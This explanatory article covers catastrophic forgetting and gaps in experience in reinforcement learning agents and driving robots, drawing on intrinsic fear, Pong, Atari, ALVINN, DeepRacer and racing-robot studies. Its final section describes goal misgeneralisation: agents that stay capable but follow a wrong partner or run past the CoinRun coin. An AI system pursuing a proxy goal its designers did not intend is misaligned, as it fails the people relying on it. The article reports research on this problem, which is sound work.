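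2. At each training step, the fear model gets half its examples from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the fear model's output from the target that the DQN learns from.

Half of the fear model's data therefore comes from danger, however rarely the agent meets it. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all of them. The new target, which the paper writes without a discount factor, is:

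target = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the danger in the next state, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5 steps. A next state with an estimated danger of 10% lowered the target by 4, more than the agent could earn in four turns. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

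Agents needed a fear radius of 20 on Cart-Pole. With a shorter radius, some survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late for the agent to save the pole. On the better runs, it often gave estimates between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradual warning gave the DQN more to learn from.

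They also tried to reduce forgetting more directly by replaying the catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent seems to need a danger zone that extends back from the catastrophe. One possible reason is that replaying a fall directly updates only the value of the final step, and the effect reaches earlier states through value estimates that are still changing. The fear model lowers the targets for the whole approach to the edge at once.

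A penalty for danger might also scare the agent away from the best policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then:

loss in average reward ≤ λ × ε

With a λ of 0.5 and an ε of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. There is no loss if some best policy never enters the danger zone. A second theorem covers a fear model that makes mistakes, and shows that the resulting loss shrinks as the model learns from more examples.

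The guarantee is weakest in problems like Adventure Seeker, where the highest rewards lie beside the edge. With a λ of 40, the limit exceeds the largest possible average reward of 1 unless ε is below 2.5%. Both theorems compare the best policy under each reward, so they don't guarantee that a neural network will find either policy.

Results on three Atari games were mixed, and only some are relevant to forgetting. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5. In *Asteroids*, agents with intrinsic fear scored more and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In *Seaquest* they scored more but died about as often, perhaps because the extra points made some deaths worthwhile. The largest improvement came in *Freeway*, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, so it had no skill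 to forget. The fear model helped by adding a signal where reward was very sparse.

For the robot in the yard, intrinsic fear could preserve the knowledge that sliding onto the grass is bad, but not the ability to drive left bends. The robot could keep its fear low by avoiding left bends.

More recent work also uses warnings that outlast the experiences behind them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and penalizes the agent for entering similar ones. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains the agent to maximize reward while keeping its average predicted fear below a limit.

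### Switching learning off in Pong

An agent that keeps making an old mistake may be doing so by chance rather than because it has forgotten. Most agents choose some actions at random, so they can take a harmful action even after learning to give it a low probability. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran a test that distinguishes chance from forgetting.

In an experiment with *Pong*, a video game version of table tennis, researchers defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. For the first few hours, a human watched the agent and blocked every move that would have taken the paddle there. A separate network learned to imitate the human's decisions and then took over the blocking.

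The researchers compared this agent with one that lost its protection after the human stopped watching. From then on, the second agent could enter the forbidden zone but received a penalty each time. The penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so entering was never worthwhile. The agent learned to stay out most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

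As an agent improves, it also sees fewer examples of the mistake. While the human was watching, about one observation in 166 involved a catastrophe. After 200,000 frames of play, once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, about one in 100,000 did.

To find out why the mistakes continued, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the protected agent tried to enter the zone with learning on and with learning off. In each case, they tested it both when it sampled actions from its policy's probabilities, as usual, and when it always took the most probable action.

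| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

Random choices explain at most a small part of the problem. If they were the main cause, the rate should have fallen when they were removed, but with learning on it was higher without them. Switching learning off cut the rate by three quarters when choices were random and brought it to zero when they were not.

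The researchers also tracked the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability kept swinging between about 10⁻⁹, or almost never, and 0.3, or about once in every three opportunities.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that these results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting, with the agent occasionally making the mistake and relearning how bad it is. The agent had learned to avoid the zone, since its policy sometimes made the mistake almost impossible. The penalty was probably large enough, because the agent could not have gained overall by accepting it.

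The test doesn't establish exactly how the updates did the damage. Learning from other parts of the game could have interfered, but the updates could also have been too large or too noisy. Switching learning off doesn't reliably fix the problem, because it preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment. If the agent is making the mistake often when learning stops, it will keep making it.

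### Interference within a single game

Researchers designed both Adventure Seeker and the forbidden zone in *Pong*, but Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for interference in ordinary Atari games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Earlier researchers had mostly treated each game as one task and expected forgetting only when an agent moved from one game to another.

Their main experiment is named after *Memento*, a film about a man with amnesia. They trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then created a second agent with its own copy of the network. The second agent started every run from the point where the first had got stuck, and it trained only on what came after. Nothing it learned could damage the first agent's ability to reach that point. If the second agent made progress, interference might have been holding the first one back.

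The clearest example was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a series of rooms full of traps. The first agent was Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN, with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Its score stopped rising at 6,600, even with more training. The second agent regularly passed that score and reached a maximum of 14,500. It also made progress when it started with random weights.

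The first agent did not get past 6,600 even with longer training or a larger network. Its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the plateau. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the agent could not learn from this experience without getting worse at the earlier rooms.

They then repeated the experiment on all the Atari games, using Rainbow without the added reward. The second agent did better in 75% of games, with a median improvement of 25%. For a plain DQN, the median improvement was 17%. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gave at most 7.4%.

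The second agent also spends all its time on the later part of the game, while the first has to play through the earlier part to get there. Some of the improvement could come from this extra practice, and training the original agent for longer or making it larger doesn't fully control for that. When the second agents started from a variety of points instead of one, the median improvement fell to 11.9%, although Fedus and colleagues attribute this to the task being harder.

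In a second experiment, Fedus and colleagues measured interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time, and measured how its prediction errors changed on all the others. They held the training targets fixed, so any change came from the shared weights.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. An agent that trains on later segments can therefore lose some of the skill it needs to reach them.

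In *Pong*, training on one segment generally reduced errors throughout the game. The same was mostly true of *Q\*bert*, except for its opening segment. The second agents had made little progress in either game, so the results of the two experiments are consistent.

The result for *Pong* is compatible with that of Saunders and colleagues, who studied a different kind of situation and used a different learning algorithm. One rally in *Pong* looks much like another whatever the score, so practice in one segment is useful in the rest. The forbidden zone was an exception to the normal rules of the game, and the agent almost stopped visiting it. A network can therefore generalise well across most of a game and still lose a rule about one rare part of it.

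Fedus and colleagues also examined why the replay buffer had not prevented the problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rainbow draws more often on experiences with large prediction errors. Early in training, it drew almost only on the first segment because it had not yet reached the others. Later it drew on all of them, then almost only on the last, and after that its focus shifted back and forth. Drawing evenly from the buffer can still give uneven data, because an agent that lingers at the edge of what it knows fills the buffer with experience from there.

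### When one skill suppresses another

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) mathematically analyzes what happens when interference combines with an agent's control over its own data. The simplest example has two situations and two actions, with one correct action in each situation. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

In the yard, the robot meets left and right bends equally often and must steer left or right at each one. Its policy has separate parameters for each kind of bend, plus one shared parameter for its general tendency to steer right. Practice in right bends raises this shared tendency, and practice in left bends lowers it.

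Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths and ranges from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to +1, when they point in the same direction. In their example, the cosine is always −1/2.

Let R be the probability that the robot steers correctly in a right bend, and L the probability that it does so in a left bend. Write u for R × (1 − R) and v for L × (1 − L). If the robot learns by policy gradient in very small steps, the probabilities change at these rates:

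rate of change of R = 2u² − uv

rate of change of L = 2v² − uv

The first term in each line comes from practice in that kind of bend, and −uv comes from interference. Suppose R is 0.5 and L is 0.1, so u is 0.25 and v is 0.09. R then rises at a rate of about 0.10, while L falls at about 0.006. The robot gets worse at left bends even though they make up half the bends it meets. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all learning.

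When the robot has mastered right bends, u is close to 0 and the interference disappears. L can then rise, but only very slowly if it has fallen far. At L = 0.01, it rises about 640 times more slowly than at L = 0.5. Overall performance stays almost flat during this time, so a researcher who looks only at the total reward might think learning has finished.

Recovery is slow because policy-gradient updates are weak for actions the robot now rarely takes. If a teacher supplied the correct action after every bend, as in supervised learning, the updates would stay strong even if the robot rarely chose that action.

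In simulations that started with poor performance, 20% of runs passed through a very flat plateau, where the total of R and L rose at a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. These plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network or table, and also when the agent kept the shared parameter but learned from supervised examples or from completely random actions. Sharing a parameter across situations did little harm unless the agent also learned from actions chosen by its current policy, and learning from those actions did little harm without the shared parameter.

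With eight situations and eight actions, the agent tended to learn the last few skills one by one, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a skill that loses out to others several times may be much weaker when the agent finally begins to learn it than it was at the start.

An agent in this example may never have had the skill it seems to lose, because L can start low and then fall further. The example still shows how interference can make an action rare, after which a lack of experience keeps it rare. Ray interference doesn't affect every agent. Schaul and colleagues point out that many deep reinforcement learning agents learn complex tasks without visible plateaus, perhaps because common design choices happen to prevent them.

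### What newer experiments add

The agents in these studies are old, and some of their networks were tiny. Later experiments show that neural networks still forget during reinforcement learning, and that how much they forget depends heavily on the algorithm and the data it keeps.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated vehicles on a series of parking tasks for 500,000 steps each. The first task was perpendicular parking and the second was diagonal parking at 25 degrees. After the switch, two of the three algorithms, PPO and Drama, rapidly lost the ability to park perpendicularly while improving at diagonal parking.

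The third algorithm, SAC, learns from a replay buffer. It kept the old skill for much longer and began to lose it only around step 1.25 million, 750,000 steps after the switch. By then, its buffer held fewer and fewer examples of perpendicular parking. Reversing the order of the tasks gave a similar result. Lipton and colleagues described the same loss of old examples from the buffer in the case of falls, and this experiment supports their account. But the researchers removed the old situation themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent's own choices would have removed it.

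SAC's buffer contained complete examples of the old task, including successful ones. In Adventure Seeker, where replay failed, Lipton and colleagues replayed catastrophic states, which show what to avoid but not what to do instead. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the tasks and algorithms also differed.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* measured forgetting by how much a learner's predictions would change on average if it trained on data drawn from those same predictions. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so a systematic change means it has lost information. By this measure, which doesn't use a task score, networks forgot in every setting the researchers tried, even when the source of the data stayed the same.

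One of those settings was a DQN on the cart-and-pole task, which they trained ten times from different random starts. Forgetting rose while the agent was taking in new information and fell as its learning settled. This confirms that updates still erase information in the kind of agent Lipton and colleagues studied, but it doesn't show whether the agent would keep dropping the pole, because a network can lose information without an immediate drop in performance.

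The same paper found that some forgetting can be useful. When the researchers varied the design of their networks on a simple prediction task, the networks that forgot least were not the fastest to learn. Forgetting very little slowed adaptation, while forgetting too much made learning unstable.

It also proves that an exact Bayesian learner doesn't forget. Such a learner assigns a probability to every rule that could explain its data and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. It can change its parameters a great deal without losing what it learned from earlier data. The two-weight robot could likewise have moved to 4.67 and −3.33 and kept its ability to take left bends. Forgetting therefore comes from how ordinary training changes the weights, not from the fact that they change.

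The interference formula predicts that forgetting should depend on how much two situations overlap inside the network, but in large networks that overlap is hard to know in advance. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have not yet quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks in reinforcement learning. So nobody can work out from a description of the yard alone how many right bends it would take for a robot to lose its ability to handle left bends.

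## What has happened with robots that learned to drive and navigate?

Both failures came up early in research on self-driving vehicles. Pomerleau described them in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), while teaching a van to steer itself at Carnegie Mellon University. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning, and had no reward. But the driver's good habits still determined which situations appeared in its training data.

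### Learning to steer from a human driver

The network passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered towards the centre of the most active group of output units.

Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took a computer about six hours to generate. He judged that scenes for multi-lane or off-road driving would be far too complex to produce this way. The network also did not learn to take sharp curves when the artificial roads curved less than the test road. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a journal article on the same project, reports that the network had trouble with such curves.

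Pomerleau then switched to training the network while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour. The latest camera image was the input, and the driver's current steering was the correct answer. He saw two problems with this.

A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records anyone steering back from the edge. When the network drives by itself, it sometimes drifts toward the edge and hasn't learned how to return to the middle.

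The other problem is forgetting. If the driver follows a long straight road near the end of training, the network gets many similar images in a row, and its updates all favour steering straight ahead. These updates can interfere with what it had learned about curves and cause it to forget it.

### Shifted images and a balanced buffer

Pomerleau created the missing recovery examples from the images he already had:

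1. The camera takes a picture of the road, and the program records the driver's steering.
2. The program shifts and rotates the picture in 14 different ways, so that the van appears to be too far to one side or pointing at an angle. In the 1990 version, the shifts were up to 1.25 metres and the rotations up to 6 degrees in either direction.
3. For each altered picture, the program works out a new correct answer. It finds the point ahead that the driver was steering towards, and calculates the steering that would bring the displaced van to the same point.

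Suppose the driver is heading for a point 10 metres straight ahead, and an altered picture makes the van appear 1 metre too far to the right. The point is now about 6 degrees to the left, so the correct answer for this picture is a gentle left turn. The network can learn to recover without the driver ever going near the edge. (A later method, DAgger, gets its corrections from an expert, who labels the situations that the learner itself gets into.)

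To limit forgetting, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 pictures. In each cycle, the program replaced 15 old pictures with a new one and 14 altered copies of it, then trained the network once on all 200.

The choice of which pictures to remove mattered because a buffer that always discarded its oldest pictures would replace all 200 within 14 cycles. Fifty cycles took about five minutes, so at 4 miles per hour, roughly 150 metres of straight road would remove every picture of a bend.

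In the 1990 version, the program replaced old pictures with new ones that had closely matching steering. New pictures of a straight road therefore mostly replaced similar ones, and a picture that required a sharp left turn tended to stay until another like it arrived.

The 1991 version instead removed the ten pictures on which the network made the smallest errors, because it had little left to learn from them, plus five at random. The random removals kept occasional bad examples, from moments when the driver steered wrongly, from building up in the buffer. The network could not learn to fit these examples, so their errors would stay large and the first rule would tend to keep them.

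The altered pictures also help prevent forgetting, since even a straight road now provides examples of steering left and right. But they don't replace pictures of real bends, because the road in them is still straight.

After about five minutes of training, ALVINN could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not seen before. The 1990 and 1991 papers don't compare it with a network trained without the two remedies, so they don't show how much each remedy contributed or how severe the forgetting would have been without them.

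### A ditch on the wrong side

One of Pomerleau's networks learned to drive a van along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but when he turned the van round, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

He examined the network's hidden units and found that they responded only weakly to the road. The network steered mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. It had never learned to drive with the ditch on that side. It had not forgotten how, because no training took place between the two tests.

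Neither remedy could have prevented this, because a shift of 1.25 metres doesn't move a ditch to the other side of the road, and a buffer only keeps pictures the camera has taken. The driver could have solved the problem by driving the road in both directions.

Rare events cause similar gaps. A typical training run lasted four minutes and included few or no passing cars, so a passing car could later make the van drive erratically. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, notes that faster training makes this problem worse because the network sees fewer unusual situations. He modeled what such events look like and added artificial examples of them to the real pictures. A network trained this way on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles by itself, at up to 55 miles per hour.

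This remedy also covers only what its designer thinks of. A model of passing cars provides no practice with a fallen tree.

### What a collision doesn't tell a robot

A robot that learns from collisions alone gets much less information than ALVINN, which had a driver who supplied the correct steering for every picture. In *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991), Prescott and Mayhew studied a simulated robot that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions and received a negative reward each time it hit something.

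As they point out, this signal doesn't indicate when the robot made its mistake or what the mistake was. The robot may have turned into a dead end many steps before it reached the wall. The signal also doesn't indicate which turn would have been better, and it is the same for a near miss as for a wide, safe path.

A value function solves the problem of timing by gradually spreading the penalty for a collision to earlier situations. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update completely replaces the old estimate. After the first collision, the robot assigns a value of −1 to the sensor readings just before the wall. On the second approach, the readings one step earlier get a value of −0.9, and on the third, the ones before those get −0.81. The robot can then detect a drop in estimated value well before it hits anything. Prescott and Mayhew sped this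 up by updating the last four situations at once.

A penalty for collisions was still too narrow a reward. The best policy under it would be to stand still or drive in a small, safe circle, and a robot that did so would never learn to get past obstacles. The researchers added a reward for moving at a good speed. They also gave the robot an initial forward speed and set all its value estimates to the highest possible reward, so that it would favour untried behaviour.

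Before training, the robot travelled about 0.9 metres between collisions. After 50,000 steps, it travelled 47.4 metres on average over ten runs, at more than twice the speed. It performed only slightly worse in an unfamiliar layout of obstacles.

These results come from a small simulated room. The robot stored its estimates in overlapping tables rather than a standard neural network. Such tables limit interference, and these could stay small because the robot had only three distance sensors.

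### A reward for a straight track

Amazon's DeepRacer is a 1/18-scale self-driving car that learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its documentation uses a straight track to explain how to write a reward. The first example reward gives 10 for reaching the end and −1 for leaving the track. Because this reward is sparse, the car may wander for a long time and even drive backwards.

The second version rewards the car at every step according to how far along the track it is, and still gives −1 for going off. With this reward, the car learns to drive straight to the finish. According to AWS, it will not stay on the track if it is then put on a looped one. The car in this example never learned to turn because the straight track didn't require it, though the example is an illustration rather than a measured test.

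AWS says the car failed to learn to turn because its reward didn't account for turns, and advises users to reward permitted turns and penalise illegal ones. But the existing reward, unlike the one in the yard, already gives −1 to a car that runs off in a bend and a positive reward to one that gets round it. The same reward might therefore have taught the car to turn if the track had been a loop. The lack of bends in the training track matters at least as much as how the reward was written.

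AWS also suggests copying the trained car's network and training the copy with the new reward, and its instructions include choosing another track. This could in principle cause forgetting, although most loops have straight stretches on which the car would keep practising.

Missing experience can also stop a robot from using a safe route. In *Learning Robotic Navigation from Experience*, Levine and Shah (2022) describe systems that learn which routes are possible from records of a robot's own drives. The robot can learn that tall grass is passable from one drive through it, but if no drive took a certain kind of route, the system should assume that the route is impossible. This is sensible for walls, but a robot that has always avoided grass would also miss a useful shortcut through it. They acknowledge that the approach depends on the recorded drives having wide coverage, and that further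 exploration can help.

### Driving the loop both ways

A car on a looped track can get one-sided experience even if its reward treats left and right equally. A car that drives anticlockwise once around a loop that doesn't cross itself must turn left by 360 degrees more than it turns right, and on a plain oval it never turns right.

*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which the reward encouraged a car to stay near the centre of the track. Some cars always trained in the same direction, while others switched direction after every run. The researchers then tested the cars on a real copy of the track, with three attempts in each direction. Switching direction significantly improved driving. Random noise in the steering and speed helped only when combined with switching direction.

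Half the attempts went in the opposite direction, so the cars that had trained in only one direction faced bends they had never practised. This lack of practice probably explains much of the difference, as it did for the van and the ditch.

However, more variety helps only if it covers the differences that the car will meet. A car trained on two tracks completed 13 of 30 real-world attempts, compared with 12 for a car trained on one of them. Randomly changing the colours in the camera images raised the two-track car's score to 26.

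*Race to Recovery* (2026) balances left and right even more carefully. Its simulated racing car trains equally on a track and its mirror image, in both directions. Reversing a track turns left bends into right ones, but it also swaps each bend's entry and exit, so a bend that tightened now opens out. Mirroring the track keeps the entry and exit in order, so for every left bend the car also practises a right bend with the same shape and approach.

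### Learning a new place without losing the old one

None of the cases with measured results so far shows a robot losing a skill. Liu, Xiao and Stone tested for this directly in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (2021). Their four-wheeled robot had to learn to cross three very different obstacle courses, one after another, without forgetting how to cross the earlier ones.

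The robot already had a conventional planner, which tries out possible movements and picks a workable one. When the planner finds none, the robot slows down, turns on the spot or backs up. Liu and colleagues added a neural network to take over at those moments. It learns as follows:

1. The robot drives through a course with the planner and records its laser readings and movements.
2. Whenever its speed falls below 0.15 metres per second, the program treats the movement as a poor one. It searches the 300 most recently recorded moments for the most similar laser readings at which the robot was moving well.
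3. The program stores that good movement as an example, and the network learns to copy it.
4. On the next course, the program keeps some of the old examples and blocks any update that would make the network worse at them.

This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, although the robot imitates its own better moments instead of a person.

In the fourth step, the program calculates one gradient from the new examples and one from the old examples of each earlier course. If following the new gradient would increase the error on any old set, the program replaces that gradient with the closest direction that would not. The method is called Gradient Episodic Memory.

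It would also help the two-weight robot from the yard. Practice in right bends moved that robot's weights in the direction (1, 0.5), which disturbed its steering in left bends. The closest direction that leaves the left-bend output unchanged is (0.6, −0.3). Moving the original weights of 2 and −2 in that direction leads to the weights that handle both kinds of bend, about 4.67 and −3.33, so remembering a single left bend is enough to find them.

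Liu and colleagues drove the real robot through each course five times with each method. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Course | Planner alone | Network just after learning this course | After all three, without protection | After all three, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4 | 30.2 | 39.1 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 28.1 | 23.4 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.8 |

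The unprotected network lost skills it had learned. It took the robot through the second course in 23.4 seconds just after learning it, but needed 49.4 seconds after also learning the third. That was slower than with the planner alone, and the robot now averaged 0.8 collisions per run. The protected network had no collisions on any course.

It was even faster on the first two courses than the networks tested just after learning them. Liu and colleagues suggest that its more varied experience may have helped, which would be backward transfer. With only five runs per course, these small differences are less certain than the large loss on the second course.

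This protection took little memory or computing time. The program stored at most 300 training examples, or 100 from each course by the end, and the robot's own computer trained each network in under two minutes. But a person had to tell the program when a new course began. The method also can't create a skill the robot has never shown. If the planner fails everywhere, the method has no good movements to copy, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding exploration for such cases.

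### Race cars and drones on unfamiliar tracks

Recent studies of small racing vehicles have tested how well a policy works outside its training conditions. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, trained a physical one-tenth-scale car directly on the track. A conventional controller did the basic driving, and the learned policy adjusted its steering and speed. The reward function favoured progress and penalised leaving the track, so it applied to bends in both directions.

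After training the car on a 41-metre track, the researchers moved it to a 34-metre track with a different layout and the same tyres. They tried three policies that differed only in their random starting weights. One drove faster than the conventional controller after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the test.

Those two policies had never learned to handle the new layout. After practising there for one battery charge (about 20 to 30 minutes), all three completed 20 clean laps. Their average lap took 7.93 seconds, compared with 8.62 for the conventional controller. One policy had handled the new layout at once, while the other two could not after the same kind of training, so a single test can be unreliable.

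A vehicle can also fail when it is driven faster than it was in training. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) compares policies on a physical car after training in different simulators with a speed setting of 1.5 metres per second. One policy completed the test at that speed, but crashed after nine laps at 3 metres per second, eight laps at 4 and three laps at 5. A policy from another simulator completed ten laps at settings of up to 6 metres per second without crashing, although the car didn't reach the highest speeds requested. Whether a policy trained at low speed fails at higher speeds therefore also depends on the quality of the simulated experience.

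Racing drones have the same trouble with new layouts. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* that policies trained for particular tracks often crash immediately on others. They instead trained a single policy on many computer-generated tracks and report that it generalised 7.4 times better than earlier methods, including on real tracks it had never flown.

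A second drone study suggests that such gains can be limited to what varied in training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), training varied the obstacles but kept the same track layout. The resulting policy could avoid obstacles in new places but failed on new layouts. The paper attributes the failure to the limits of exploration and to how much data reinforcement learning needs. The fixed layout alone may explain it, because the drone never trained on any other.

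Robots that learn by imitation have similar gaps. In *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations* (2024), a navigation policy succeeded in 55% of difficult tests in an unfamiliar indoor setting. A modest number of extra demonstrations from that setting raised its success rate to nearly the level in its original environment. The policy had no earlier experience there to forget, so it was learning something new.

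### What happens when the replay buffer is emptied

Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, saw what appears to be forgetting on a physical race car. The car trained by reinforcement learning on four tracks in turn, for 40 to 60 minutes in total, and kept its old experience in a replay buffer. It then moved to a fifth track, where the floor had 30% to 39% less grip.

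At first, the researchers started the fifth track with an empty buffer. After a few moments of training, the car got much worse and began to drive as it had early in learning. The slippery floor alone doesn't easily explain this, because the car got worse as it trained. It had probably lost skills it had learned on the earlier tracks. The paper gives no measurements of these failed attempts, so the size of the loss is unknown.

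The solution was to begin with 5,000 samples of old experience. The program chose them by comparing each sample with its five closest neighbours and giving priority to runs that contained unusual samples. Pomerleau had also tried to keep a varied set of examples, using the driver's steering to distinguish them.

With these samples in the buffer, 15 minutes of practice on the fifth track brought the average lap down to 10.44 seconds. The best conventional controller took 10.97 seconds, and a policy that learned from scratch for about 50 minutes took 10.62. The experiment shows that old data helped the car adapt. Siegert and colleagues accepted that the car would forget some of what it had learned on the earlier tracks, but they report no later laps on them, so it is unclear how well it could still drive them.

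They also studied loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn. In simulation, an ordinary network that had trained on four tracks cut its lap time on a fifth by 0.28 seconds between the fifth and fifteenth minutes of practice. A version that regularly reset little-used units, among other changes, cut its time by 0.59 seconds. A robot that missed a skill early on may therefore have more trouble learning it later, even from the right experience.

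Forgetting also affects physical robots that learn from demonstrations. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, when researchers fine-tuned them on one real-world dataset after another. Replaying old examples helped, but only when researchers carefully chose how to mix them in and how to scale the recorded movements.

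## How does an agent behave when an untested situation arrives?

A neural network gives an output for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. A robot at its first left bend will therefore steer in some direction. How it steers depends on what it learned in other states, and it has not yet received any reward that could correct the result.

Suppose both weights in the earlier two-weight steering rule start at 0, and the robot trains only on right bends, with features (1, 0.5), until its output there is +1. Every update moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.5), so they end at (0.8, 0.4). In a left bend, with features (0.5, 1), the output is then +0.8, and the robot steers right. This is a failure to learn rather than forgetting, because the robot never knew how to drive a left bend.

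Weights of (2, −2) would also give +1 in the right bend, but −1 in the left one. As long as every bend goes right, both sets of weights earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two versions of a network can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which version training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends to learn when several fit the data.

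An agent can fail in a new situation because its skills break down or because it uses them for the wrong purpose. Shah and colleagues show both failures with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved skilfully past the obstacles but still followed the partner, losing reward and scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

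Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a representation of a goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the original rules. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the run, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can use as many different ones as they want.

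Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the far end. It sometimes touched the coin on the way but often missed it and carried on.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The random program often succeeded because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was behind the agent, which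 kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, but this figure includes runs where it died or got stuck, so the rate of goal misgeneralisation alone must be lower. Armstrong and colleagues were also presenting their own remedy, but Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with a different learning algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident.

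Koch and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, using 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. Its value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but it ran through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the value function had learned to favour.

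An agent's uncertainty doesn't reliably rise before it makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent could get help from an expert when it was unusually unsure which action to take. The help improved its results even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the far wall, when it had already passed the coin.

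### Why the reward didn't prevent this

In every training level, reaching the far end also meant reaching the coin, so a reward for either would have given the same total for every run. Policy-gradient updates depend on those totals, so they would have been the same too, and more training on these levels could not have separated the two goals.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it for doing exactly what the designers wanted. In this respect, CoinRun is closer to the straight DeepRacer track than to the yard with its narrow reward.

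Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training distinguished the coin from the far end, so it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to choose the coin. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but argue that the ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult. Realistic environments are also likely to contain features that accompany the reward in training but not later. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go right because that is a simple rule for choosing actions.

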